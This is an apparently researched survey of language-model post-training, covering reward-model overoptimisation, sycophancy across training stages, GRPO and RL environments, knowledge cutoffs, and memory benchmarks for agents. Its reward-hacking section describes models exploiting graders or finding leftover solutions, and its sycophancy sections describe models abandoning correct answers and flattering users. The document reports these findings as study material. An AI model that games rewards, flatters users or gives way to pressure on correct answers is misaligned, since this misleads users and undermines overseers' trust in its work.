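Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used 596 prompts to measure how closely models followed an earlier version of the Model Spec. In one prompt, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. The only correct response is one haiku. An AI judge, GPT-5 Thinking, read the Spec, the conversation and a short note on what to look for, then scored each response from 1 to 7, with 6 or 7 counting as compliance. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5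 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The older models had been trained to follow older versions of the Spec, which probably lowered their scores a little. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the judge.

### Reward hacking

A reward model only approximates what people want. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted the choices of contractors whose data they had not been trained on about 70% of the time. A language model trained heavily to raise a reward model's score can learn to produce answers that score well without being better. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the training score in a way the designers did not intend.

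Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Collecting human judgements throughout training would have been too expensive, so a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for people. The researchers trained other reward models, the proxies, on its judgements, and then optimised language models against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation against the proxy continued. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score follows

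R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where the constants a and b depend on, among other things, the size of the proxy and the amount of data it trained on. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). The curve returns to its starting level at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. A developer who trained that far would lose the whole improvement, provided the formula still held there.

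In these experiments, the KL penalty did not measurably raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. The penalty limits how far the model moves, but it does not make the proxy more reliable. Larger language models started with better scores and gained less from the optimisation than smaller ones, but over-optimised by about the same amount.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality for DPO and similar methods. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human ones. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. Both studies used another model in place of human judges, so quality as judged by people may peak at a different point. Similar problems have still appeared in products,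 including OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o and Cursor's programming agent.

### How much of the behaviour comes from preference tuning?

Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, even when they are wrong. Many researchers blame preference tuning for it, because raters often like agreeable answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on checkpoints of three open models: Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. The first test measured how often a model abandoned correct answers to mathematical and medical questions when faced with up to four increasingly forceful objections. The second measured agreement with opinions the user had expressed, and the third measured excessive validation in personal advice. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses.

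| Test | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Disputed answers | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Disputed answers | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
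| Personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Personal advice | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Personal advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. SFT added far more on the opinion and advice tests, up to 35 points. The final versions of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 had also gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards responses that pass a check, such as having the correct final answer. Olmo 3's score on the opinion test rose 11.7 points during this last stage, more than preference tuning added in any of the nine cases.

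Blank and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the same Olmo pipeline. They asked multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, then had the user object once. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and this rate changed little in the last stage. The other study used stronger, repeated objections, which may have made the model give way so often at every stage that the difference didn't show. For Tülu 3, both groups found that the model gave way slightly less often after DPO.

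The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Blank and colleagues swapped the labels on Olmo 3's unjudged pairs. The trained model gave way to users 35% of the time when the larger Qwen3 model's answers were labelled as preferred, and 0.6% of the time when the smaller model's were. The prompts and answers were the same, so the direction of the preference must have caused the difference. The larger Qwen3 model itself gives way 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and the trained model picked up this contrast from answers about other things. The team found no examples in the data of a model giving way to a user. No person had expressed a liking for flattery either, so the usual explanation, that models learn this behaviour from people's preference for flattery, cannot account for this case.

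This result also complicates another part of Yang and colleagues' argument. They identified a pattern of internal activity that tracks sycophancy, measured how strongly each training dataset activates it, and found the highest scores among SFT datasets. But DPO trains a model on the difference between two answers, each of which may look harmless. When Blank and colleagues trained a model to imitate only the preferred answers, sycophancy rose less than half as much as under DPO.

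It is also hard to credit habits to the right stage when the example answers for SFT come from another company's chatbot. The model may inherit habits that the chatbot acquired through its own preference tuning, and anyone comparing checkpoints would attribute them to SFT. The order of the stages matters too, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by training models along five paths, including DPO before reinforcement learning and the reverse.

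How much each training stage contributes also varies by behaviour. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined how often models silently depart from the task they were given. In a controlled run without safety data, SFT added 8.7 percentage points to the measure and DPO added another 11.5, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had mixed and modest effects. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured how often Tülu 3 and its predecessors gave confident false answers. The final rate was 3.83%, which was 13.7 times the pretrained model's rate and 37% above the rate after DPO. Most of the increase had therefore happened by the end of preference tuning, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raised the rate further.

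Some desirable habits no longer need preference tuning or written guidance. OpenAI's Model Spec used to advise models to show their working before answering difficult calculations. According to OpenAI, its models now learn to do this through reinforcement learning, presumably because working through a problem makes a correct answer more likely.

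## Is reinforcement learning on practice tasks a form of learning from the world?

Language models can learn to exploit a reward model because it only predicts what people would like. For some tasks, developers can use verifiable rewards instead, because a program can check whether a mathematics answer is correct or whether code passes its tests.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, almost entirely with rewards of this kind. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company skipped SFT and rewarded only a correct final answer and the right format, leaving the reasoning to the model. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses also grew longer as it more often checked its steps and tried alternatives. DeepSeek used no reward model for these tasks because it had seen reward hacking in large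 training runs. The later R1 model received preference-based rewards, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final stage, because using them for longer seemed to lead to reward hacking.

### Attempt, check, update

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. The usual RLHF loop needs a separate network to estimate what score to expect on a prompt, whereas GRPO simply takes the group's average. If the G attempts earn rewards r_1, …, r_G, attempt i has the advantage

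A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

If the model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, about +1.7, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.43, about −0.6. The update pushes up the probability of tokens in the correct attempts and pushes down the probability of tokens in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. The training method limits the credit given for changing a token's probability, which keeps single updates from going too far.

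With one success in eight, the successful attempt would get an advantage of about +2.6. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation biases training toward problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step. Over 10,400 steps, that makes about 5.3 million attempts.

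### Training environments and who builds them

Unlike a model solving mathematics problems, a model learning to repair software or fill in forms needs something to act on, such as a set of files or a simulated application. A training environment provides this, along with the actions the model can take. Each task has an instruction and a grader, which may be a program or another language model with a list of criteria.

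Barber and Denain, who gathered information from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, give several examples of practice environments. One contains a code repository with a failing test. The model edits the files, and the grader runs the tests again. Another imitates Airbnb, and a task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a certain city on certain dates. The people they interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model may look up the solution online or find it in a later version of the code that somebody forgot to remove.

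Tasks also need the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time at the start, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches around 70%. At a success rate of 2%, a group of 16 attempts has a 28% chance of containing at least one success, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance.

Many of the environments come from specialised start-ups, older data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge, and the AI companies' own staff. Some developers, such as Cursor, can build tasks from their users' data. According to SemiAnalysis, AI companies outsource much of the slow work of replicating websites. Barber and Denain report prices of about $20,000 for a website replica, around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, and usually $200 to $2,000 for a single task. They also cite a September 2025 report in The Information that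 Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. Computing costs far more. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on research and development compute at about $19 billion, roughly double the 2025 figure.

Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that one task uses $480 of compute per training run and $2,400 over five runs, which would justify paying a substantial price for the task. Mechanize sells environments, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion. The estimate assumes 64 attempts per task, citing DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's paper gives 16. With 16 attempts, the same calculation gives $120 per run and $600 over five.

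Xiaomi reports in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) that a full reinforcement learning run cost $2.6 million for its larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one. Each step uses 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 25,000 attempts and 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. R1-Zero's steps contained 512 attempts of at most 65,536 tokens, so Xiaomi trained on at least 80 times as many tokens per step. The larger model's score on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during the run. Nearly 13% of the cost went on grading, because Xiaomi uses models to compare the attempts in a group and separate good solutions from ones that merely pass the tests, so the reward again depends partly on judgement.

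### Does practice count as experience?

In this kind of training, the model acts, the environment responds, and the model's weights change according to the results of its own attempts, so nobody has to demonstrate a solution. Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that AI systems will come to learn mainly from experience, and they cite DeepSeek's work as an early sign. They also cite AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof system.

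One could object that this isn't learning from the world because people choose the tasks and rewards, the settings are simulated, and the learning stops at release. The first objection is weak because it would also exclude clear cases of learning. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, although people are part of that experience, and a pupil who practises problems from a textbook is surely learning too. The objection about simulation is stronger. Reinforcement learning mastered chess and Go years ago, but those were closed problems with one exact reward, and Silver and Sutton say that this approach did not extend to open-ended problems. For a deployed model, the most important objection is that learning stops at release, because training that has already finished can't teach the model anything from its users.

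Silver and Sutton describe four features of the agents they expect, and current training can be measured against each.

Some researchers want an agent to adapt over months or years within one long stream of experience, as a health assistant might after following someone's sleep and exercise. Current training doesn't work this way. Xiaomi's model can work with up to a million tokens of context, but each training attempt is still a separate episode, and only updates to the weights carry anything over to the next. Those updates stop after the model is released.

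Training does much better on the criterion of grounded actions and observations, which requires the agent to deal with its surroundings directly and not only by talking to people. Models run code and operate software during training, and when a program crashes, the error is real. A copy of a booking site is a weaker case because no real guest stays in the flat and can discover that it doesn't match the listing. Training therefore meets this criterion for programming, but it only simulates much office work.

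Rewards are grounded if they measure the consequences of an action instead of an expert's opinion of it. A software test does this, but only for what its writer thought to test. A mathematics answer key is a more doubtful case, because it rewards the model for matching an answer that people already had, and Silver and Sutton warn that training to match expert answers can pass on the experts' mistakes. Grading by a language model with a list of criteria is even further from measuring real consequences, and closer to RLHF. The rewards used in current training are therefore only partly grounded.

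The same goes for reasoning from experience. R1-Zero developed useful reasoning habits without human examples in post-training, but it started from a model pretrained on human text, and it reasoned in human language. Silver and Sutton expect agents to discover more efficient, non-human ways of thinking, whereas DeepSeek made R1's reasoning more human-like. Because R1-Zero had mixed languages in its reasoning, DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of examples in a readable, human style, then rewarded it for keeping to one language, although that reward slightly lowered performance. Silver and Sutton also want agents to predict how their actions will affect the world, which R1 was not directly rewarded for doing.

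### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Practice might still teach a model little if it only made existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving a problem within k attempts is

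1 − (1 − p)^k

Imagine a pretrained model that solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%, but its pass@128 has fallen from 99.9% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared pretrained models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained on verifiable rewards, using mathematics benchmarks, and ran similar comparisons for programming and visual problems. The trained versions solved more problems at small k, but the starting models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, Minerva, the 32-billion-weight starting model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its trained version. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. By contrast, distillation, which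 trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised pass@k at every k.

A model can reach a right answer by a lucky guess, and this is more likely when k, the number of attempts, is large. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, and found that the trained models then did better at every k. Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading the starting model's solutions to the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one solution had sound reasoning. The sample is small, but the same crossover appeared in programming, where guesses rarely pass a full set of tests. Lucky guesses probably explain only part of the result.

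The benchmarks may be a larger problem, because pretraining data includes a lot of ordinary mathematics and programming. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by pretraining small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems in that range. It raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42%, but only if the model practised on problems slightly longer than those it had seen (11 to 14 operations). Answers counted as correct only if the reasoning was also correct.

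Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, looked for specific new methods. They taught Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, to simplify logical circuits one step at a time. They then set problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for the token limit, so the model had to merge several steps into one. Before GRPO, the model rarely solved these problems even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four rising levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each, and every success used at least one valid shortcut. One shortcut relies on the fact that "Y or Y, but not both" is always false. The model applied it correctly to 7 of 9 circuits, although it had not been demonstrated in any training example or required by any training problem.

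In a related experiment with an artificial grammar, Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a model to imitate its own successful attempts. It improved quickly, then levelled off and used many invalid shortcuts. A successful attempt may contain a bad step, which the model learns to imitate along with the rest. GRPO also rewards a bad step when the attempt succeeds, but penalises it when the attempt fails, so steps that are more common in failures become less likely.

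Other experiments have not found models learning new methods through reinforcement learning. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught versions of a model with 1.5 billion weights to solve puzzles by calculating forwards, by working backwards, or by using either method at random. During reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, the versions that knew only one method levelled off at about 60% and 50% accuracy. The version that knew both reached at least 95% by learning which method suited which puzzle.

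The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models that had learned two functions, f and g, separately then learned the combination f(g(x)) through reinforcement learning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues would class this as improving an existing strategy. But many skills that people call new also combine old ones, and an ability that appears once in a thousand attempts is of little use to someone who can't recognise the right attempt.

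A model can also gain and lose abilities at the same time, which pass@k alone won't show. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on chess puzzles. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning brought out correct moves that the models had almost never made before. It also reinforced wrong moves, and pass@16 hardly changed in the larger models.

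Using tools might make more difference, because an agent can act on what it has just found out. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave agents 64 attempts at questions that required two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. The starting model solved 77 of 100, the version trained with reinforcement learning 81, and a version trained to imitate expert solutions to the same practice problems 73. The gain over the starting model is weak evidence, because the reinforcement learning version solved only five problems that the starting model missed, and missed one that it had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The evidence for an advantage over imitation is stronger, because the reinforcement learning version solved nine problems that the imitation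 version missed, and missed only one that it solved.

Reinforcement learning needs some success to build on. Qu found that small models could master every component of a task and still fail to learn the combination if no complete solution appeared during training. A modest number of worked examples of the combination was enough for them to start learning it. Rewarding partial progress can also help. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), it raised the rate of one behaviour from about 0.5% to nearly 50%, after rewarding only complete success had failed.

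Practice can therefore add abilities that the starting model would almost never have shown, although it builds them from what the model learned in earlier training. All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, compared with about a trillion in Xiaomi's larger model, and Yue and colleagues suggested that larger runs and longer interaction might change their result. Even a model that only became more reliable at what it could already do would have learned from its own attempts, as a pianist does by practicing a familiar piece.

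### Patel's argument from environments

Companies pay for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) sees this spending as a sign of weakness. He argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, human-level general AI is not close. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the practice to expert systems, an older kind of AI for which specialists had to spell out their knowledge.

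Patel's best example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that one could easily train a model to do that. Patel agrees that it's possible, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist's next task would need another training run. A human colleague would learn both the laboratory's slides and the next task from a few explanations.

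Patel considers the obvious reply that a developer can teach a skill once and share it with every copy of the model, instead of paying for each customer's copy to learn it again. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but answers that most jobs also depend on knowledge specific to one company. This concession weakens the argument from environments. If it makes sense to teach common tools in advance even to a model that could learn them on the job, then buying environments for that purpose is not evidence that the model can't. A developer who expects models to learn on the job in three years also has a reason to buy environments now, because it still has to sell a model this year. Patel may well be right about company-specific knowledge, but tests of agents at work would be better evidence for that claim than what developers buy.

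Patel also doubts that a predefined set of skills is enough to do a job, and some experimental evidence supports him. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising skills separately may not prepare a model for tasks that combine them, and that practising the combined tasks also improves the separate skills. Developers can respond by buying longer tasks, in which Barber and Denain report growing interest. Longer tasks would help with the parts of a job that many companies share, but not with the parts specific to one workplace, such as a particular laboratory's slides.

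Another reply is that developers only need this training to build an automated AI researcher, which could then work out how to make models learn on the job. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that has defeated people for most of a century, and adds that nobody needs to teach a model PowerPoint to automate research. In the second objection, Patel overlooks developers' need for paying customers. The first is harder to dismiss. It looks weaker than it did in December 2025, given Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, but leading tasks under supervision is still a long way from inventing a new method of learning.

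## What can a model learn while its weights stay fixed?

A model with fixed weights can still use information that did not exist during its training if that information is in its input. For a single fact, such as a supplier's new address, that may be enough. Getting better at a job over several weeks is harder, because the model has to work out from its own successes and failures what is worth keeping, then apply it to tasks that are never quite the same.

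### Knowledge cutoffs

Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for its four current models, Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The table compares the release dates and stated cutoffs of some Claude models from 2026.

| Model | Released | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | January 2026 |
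| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | June 2026 |

These models were two to six months out of date when they came out. A new version doesn't necessarily have newer information, since Fable 5.2 has the same cutoff as Fable 5.1. The gap also widens while a model is in service. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the company will not retire that model before September 2027, when its training data will be at least 14 months old.

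Newer training data goes into the next Claude model, and existing models keep their cutoffs. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists a separate fixed cutoff date for each model. The page begins with the remark that the company is constantly updating Claude's data, which could be misread to mean that existing models receive the updates.

A model's effective cutoff, the date up to which it answers reliably, can be earlier than its stated cutoff because people go on writing about an event for years. Data collected at the end of June contains the first news reports of an election held that month, but not the later analyses, court rulings and encyclopedia articles. The previous office-holder's name may therefore appear thousands of times more often than the new one's. Web archives also contain old copies of pages that have since changed. Olmo 3's developers kept the most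 recent of several near-identical pages, which reduces this problem but doesn't help when the collection has no newer copy of an outdated page.

Anthropic lists a reliable-knowledge cutoff separately from the training-data cutoff. For Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, both cutoffs fall in the same month, but the training data probably still covers the last few months before then more thinly than the year before them.

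### Supplying later facts

Developers get around the cutoff by adding newer text to the input. In a web search, the model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the surrounding program inserts passages from them before the model answers. For a company's own files, the program commonly splits them into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the user's question in the same way and inserts the passages whose numbers are closest. Both methods are forms of retrieval. If d is the retrieved text, the answer comes from p_θ(y|x, d), with the same weights θ as before.

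A developer can also write recent facts into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Anthropic lists May 2026 as Claude Opus 5's cutoff. In June, the company suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for almost three weeks to comply with US export controls. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes a notice in Opus 5's system prompt that includes the dates and the statement that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". Such notices work well for a few facts that the developer expects users to ask about, but nobody could list everything that has happened since May.

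Retrieval can fail because a model whose weights supply a confident but outdated answer may not search at all, or because the search returns the wrong pages. Even when the right passage is in the input, the weights still affect the probability of every token. If they make the old answer likely enough, the model may repeat it despite the passage. But a model that always followed retrieved text would repeat any false page the search returned.

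### Keeping experience in the input

In-context learning works for methods as well as facts. If the input lists several product codes with their warehouse locations, followed by one more code, a model can often infer the rule and give the missing location. Pretraining text is full of lists, tables and recurring formats, so a model that picks up the pattern in the preceding text predicts the next token better.

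*Continual Learning Exam* dates this use of worked examples to 2020 research on large language models, and agents that save lessons for later tasks to 2023. *CLIN* (2023) describes one such agent, which kept written lessons between attempts. The Allen Institute for AI tested it on simulated science tasks such as growing a plant. On repeated attempts at the same task, CLIN scored 23 points higher than Reflexion, an earlier agent that also reflected on its failures. In new surroundings, its old lessons added 4 points on the first attempt, and updating them added another 17. On new kinds of task, the old lessons added 13 points, and updating them added another 7.

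The simplest way to keep experience is to leave all of it in the input. This loses nothing until the context window is full, and a detail that seemed unimportant at first is still there when a later task needs it. The main drawback is cost. Suppose each of 100 turns adds 1,000 tokens, and the program resends the whole conversation every time. The conversation ends up 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed

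1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5.05 million

input tokens. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million, that comes to about $50. Caching, which stores intermediate results for text that the model has already processed, reduces the bill to about $2.50, because Anthropic charges $12.50 per million tokens to store new text and $0.25 to reuse it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, reuse cost $1 per million with that model, so long histories have become considerably cheaper. The stored results expire after five minutes or an hour, however, and a user who returns the next day has to pay to process the full history again.

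Programs can also shorten the input. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with growing contexts, describes several ways to do this. Context editing deletes material according to fixed rules. This takes little computation, but a rule that removes old tool results can also remove an error message the model still needs. In programmatic tool calling, the model writes code that uses the tools and returns only the final result. If the code adds up 500 invoices, the model receives only the total, so it can't detect a duplicate invoice.

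In compaction, a model's summary replaces the older part of a conversation. The summary keeps the general course of events but loses details. A summary of the conversation about the supplier might record that the user corrected the payment terms but leave out the figure of 60 days. Any summarizer has to guess which details later tasks will need.

With a memory tool, the model can create, read, change and delete files that persist between conversations. These files can last indefinitely and take up little space, but they contain only what the model wrote down and have no effect unless the model opens them again. Mem0, a widely tested memory system, automates the writing and reading by extracting short memories as the model works and retrieving the most relevant ones later. However, a fact is effectively lost if the extraction misses it or the later search doesn't match its wording.

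Repeated rewriting can ruin good notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a "brevity bias" in which methods that improve prompts automatically tend to end up with short, generic instructions. It also describes "context collapse", which happened when a model had to rewrite all its notes after every step of the AppWorld benchmark. Once the notes had grown long, the model tended to compress them into a much shorter summary, and its performance dropped sharply. The paper's proposed method, ACE, keeps a playbook of detailed advice and reusable code, and edits individual entries instead of rewriting everything. This keeps useful entries from being lost in a summary, but wrong entries also remain until an edit removes them.

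### Measuring what a system has learned

A system's scores may rise during a series of tasks because the later tasks are easier, and a high average may only mean that the underlying model was good from the start. To separate learning from these effects, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested each system in stateful runs, where it kept its history from one problem to the next, and in a stateless run, where it started each problem afresh.

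The benchmark has 301 problems in six series. Each series has a hidden regularity that the agent could not know from pretraining but can discover while working through the problems. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

| Series | Problems | What an agent can learn | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans of a frequency band | Which transmitters exist, including those that are silent at the moment | Overlap with the frequencies actually in use |
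| Software | 19 bugs in two Python projects | Where the relevant code and tests are | How few steps a correct repair takes |
| Disease studies | 20 datasets about a fictional disease | Which traits affect survival across studies | Information gained over a naive forecast |
| Database | 40 questions about product reviews | What the tables and columns mean | How few queries a correct answer takes |
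| Poker | 120 hands | The opponent's fixed strategy | Profit |
| Sales | 12 yearly forecasts for a furniture chain | Growth rates of products and stores | Accuracy of the forecast |

The main measure is

normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

where "stateful" and "stateless" are the average scores with and without history. A system that scores 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, when the maximum is 1.00, has a gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25%. It has achieved a quarter of the improvement that was open to it. For poker and the disease studies, where no one could get a perfect score, the maximum is an estimate of what a player or forecaster who knew the hidden regularity would achieve.

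Asawa and colleagues tested twelve systems built on models from late 2025 and spring 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the input gained the most, 25.4%. More capable models did not always learn more. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% with its full history, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%, while the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%.

The next table gives the gains, in per cent, for seven of the systems. The averages and their 95% confidence intervals come from Asawa and colleagues, and the figures for each series were calculated by applying their formula to their totals. "Notepad" means that the model updates structured notes at each turn and receives them at the start of the next step. Claude Code compacts long conversations automatically.

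| System | Radio | Software | Disease | Database | Poker | Sales | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, full history | 24 | 23 | 7 | 25 | 3 | 71 | 25.4 ± 3.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 35 | 6 | −13 | 44 | 7 | 65 | 23.9 ± 5.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 23 | 8 | 16 | 11 | −25 | 75 | 18.2 ± 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 38 | 7 | −2 | 24 | −4 | 57 | 20.1 ± 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 | 20 | 27 | −3 | 36 | −2 | 42 | 20.2 ± 5.9 |
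| GPT-5.4, ACE | 0 | 18 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 13 | 8.6 ± 2.5 |
| GPT-5.4, notepad | 17 | 6 | −48 | 19 | 0 | 53 | 7.8 ± 3.0 |

The systems learned most from the sales series. Each year's data export disappears after use, but the agent's workspace persists, so an agent can save the old figures and even a trained forecasting program. They learned least from the disease studies, apparently because misleading correlations in the data confused them. Gains in poker were also small, even though one of the opponents calls every bet, which a person would soon notice and exploit. Sonnet 4.6 won about 2.8 big blinds per hand with its full history and 2.6 without any history (a big blind is the larger of poker's two forced bets). The estimated maximum was 9.5.

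### Does a full history beat a memory system?

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than systems designed to manage memory. Their results support this for ACE, which gained less than half as much as the full history with the same model and cost more than three times as much. But Mem0 tied with the full history on both gain and cost, so the results don't support the conclusion for Mem0. The two also differed widely on individual series. Mem0 did better on the software and database series, where an agent mainly needs to look up separate facts, such as the location of a file or the meaning of a column. The full history did better on radio monitoring and sales, where the agent has to combine many observations. These different demands could explain the pattern, but two series of each kind are too few to establish this.

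The notepad's low average with GPT-5.4 comes mostly from the disease studies. Over the other five series, its gain averages 19%, compared with 24% for the full history. Its −48% on the disease studies is also less certain than it looks, because Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times with its history but only once without it. Without history, the five systems that used GPT-5.4 had total scores on these studies ranging from 0.38 to 1.38, and the notepad system happened to have the highest. Measured against the full-history system's score without history, the notepad's loss would have been 23%. The confidence intervals are probably all too narrow, because they reflect the variation between the five runs with history but not the uncertainty in the single run without it.

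Still, notes can do harm. Over the 120 poker hands, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds without its notepad, when it forgot every hand, and an average of 115 when it could keep notes on its opponents.

Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, lists the same twelve systems on its public *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, with somewhat different averages. Gain measures how much a system improves, and reward measures how well it performs. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 has a higher gain than the full history (0.224 to 0.189) but a lower reward (0.148 to 0.189). The notepad's gain with the same model is 0.156, twice the figure in the paper. The ranking of the systems depends partly on how one averages six very different series.

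Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), an interview with Asawa, mentions a system that had eight times the cost and a third of the gain. The system must be ACE, but the figures seem to come from different comparisons. ACE cost about eight times as much as the cheapest system, Gemini 3 Flash with its full history, and had about a third of the gain of the best, Sonnet 4.6. Compared with the same model using its full history, ACE cost 3.4 times as much and had 43% of the gain.

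### When old knowledge stops being true

The database series tests whether an agent can also unlearn. The database contains Amazon product reviews in three categories. Its column names are abbreviated and its formats are deliberately inconsistent. For example, prices in the electronics category are whole numbers of cents, while the other two categories use dollars. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each question. A correct answer earns the unused share of that budget, and a wrong one earns nothing.

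One question is how many verified purchases there are in electronics. An agent that has already learned which table holds the electronics reviews, and that the "vrf" column marks verified purchases, can answer with one query, while an agent without a history needs two or three. Sonnet 4.6 also failed many questions when it had no history, so much of its gain from having one came from avoiding failures.

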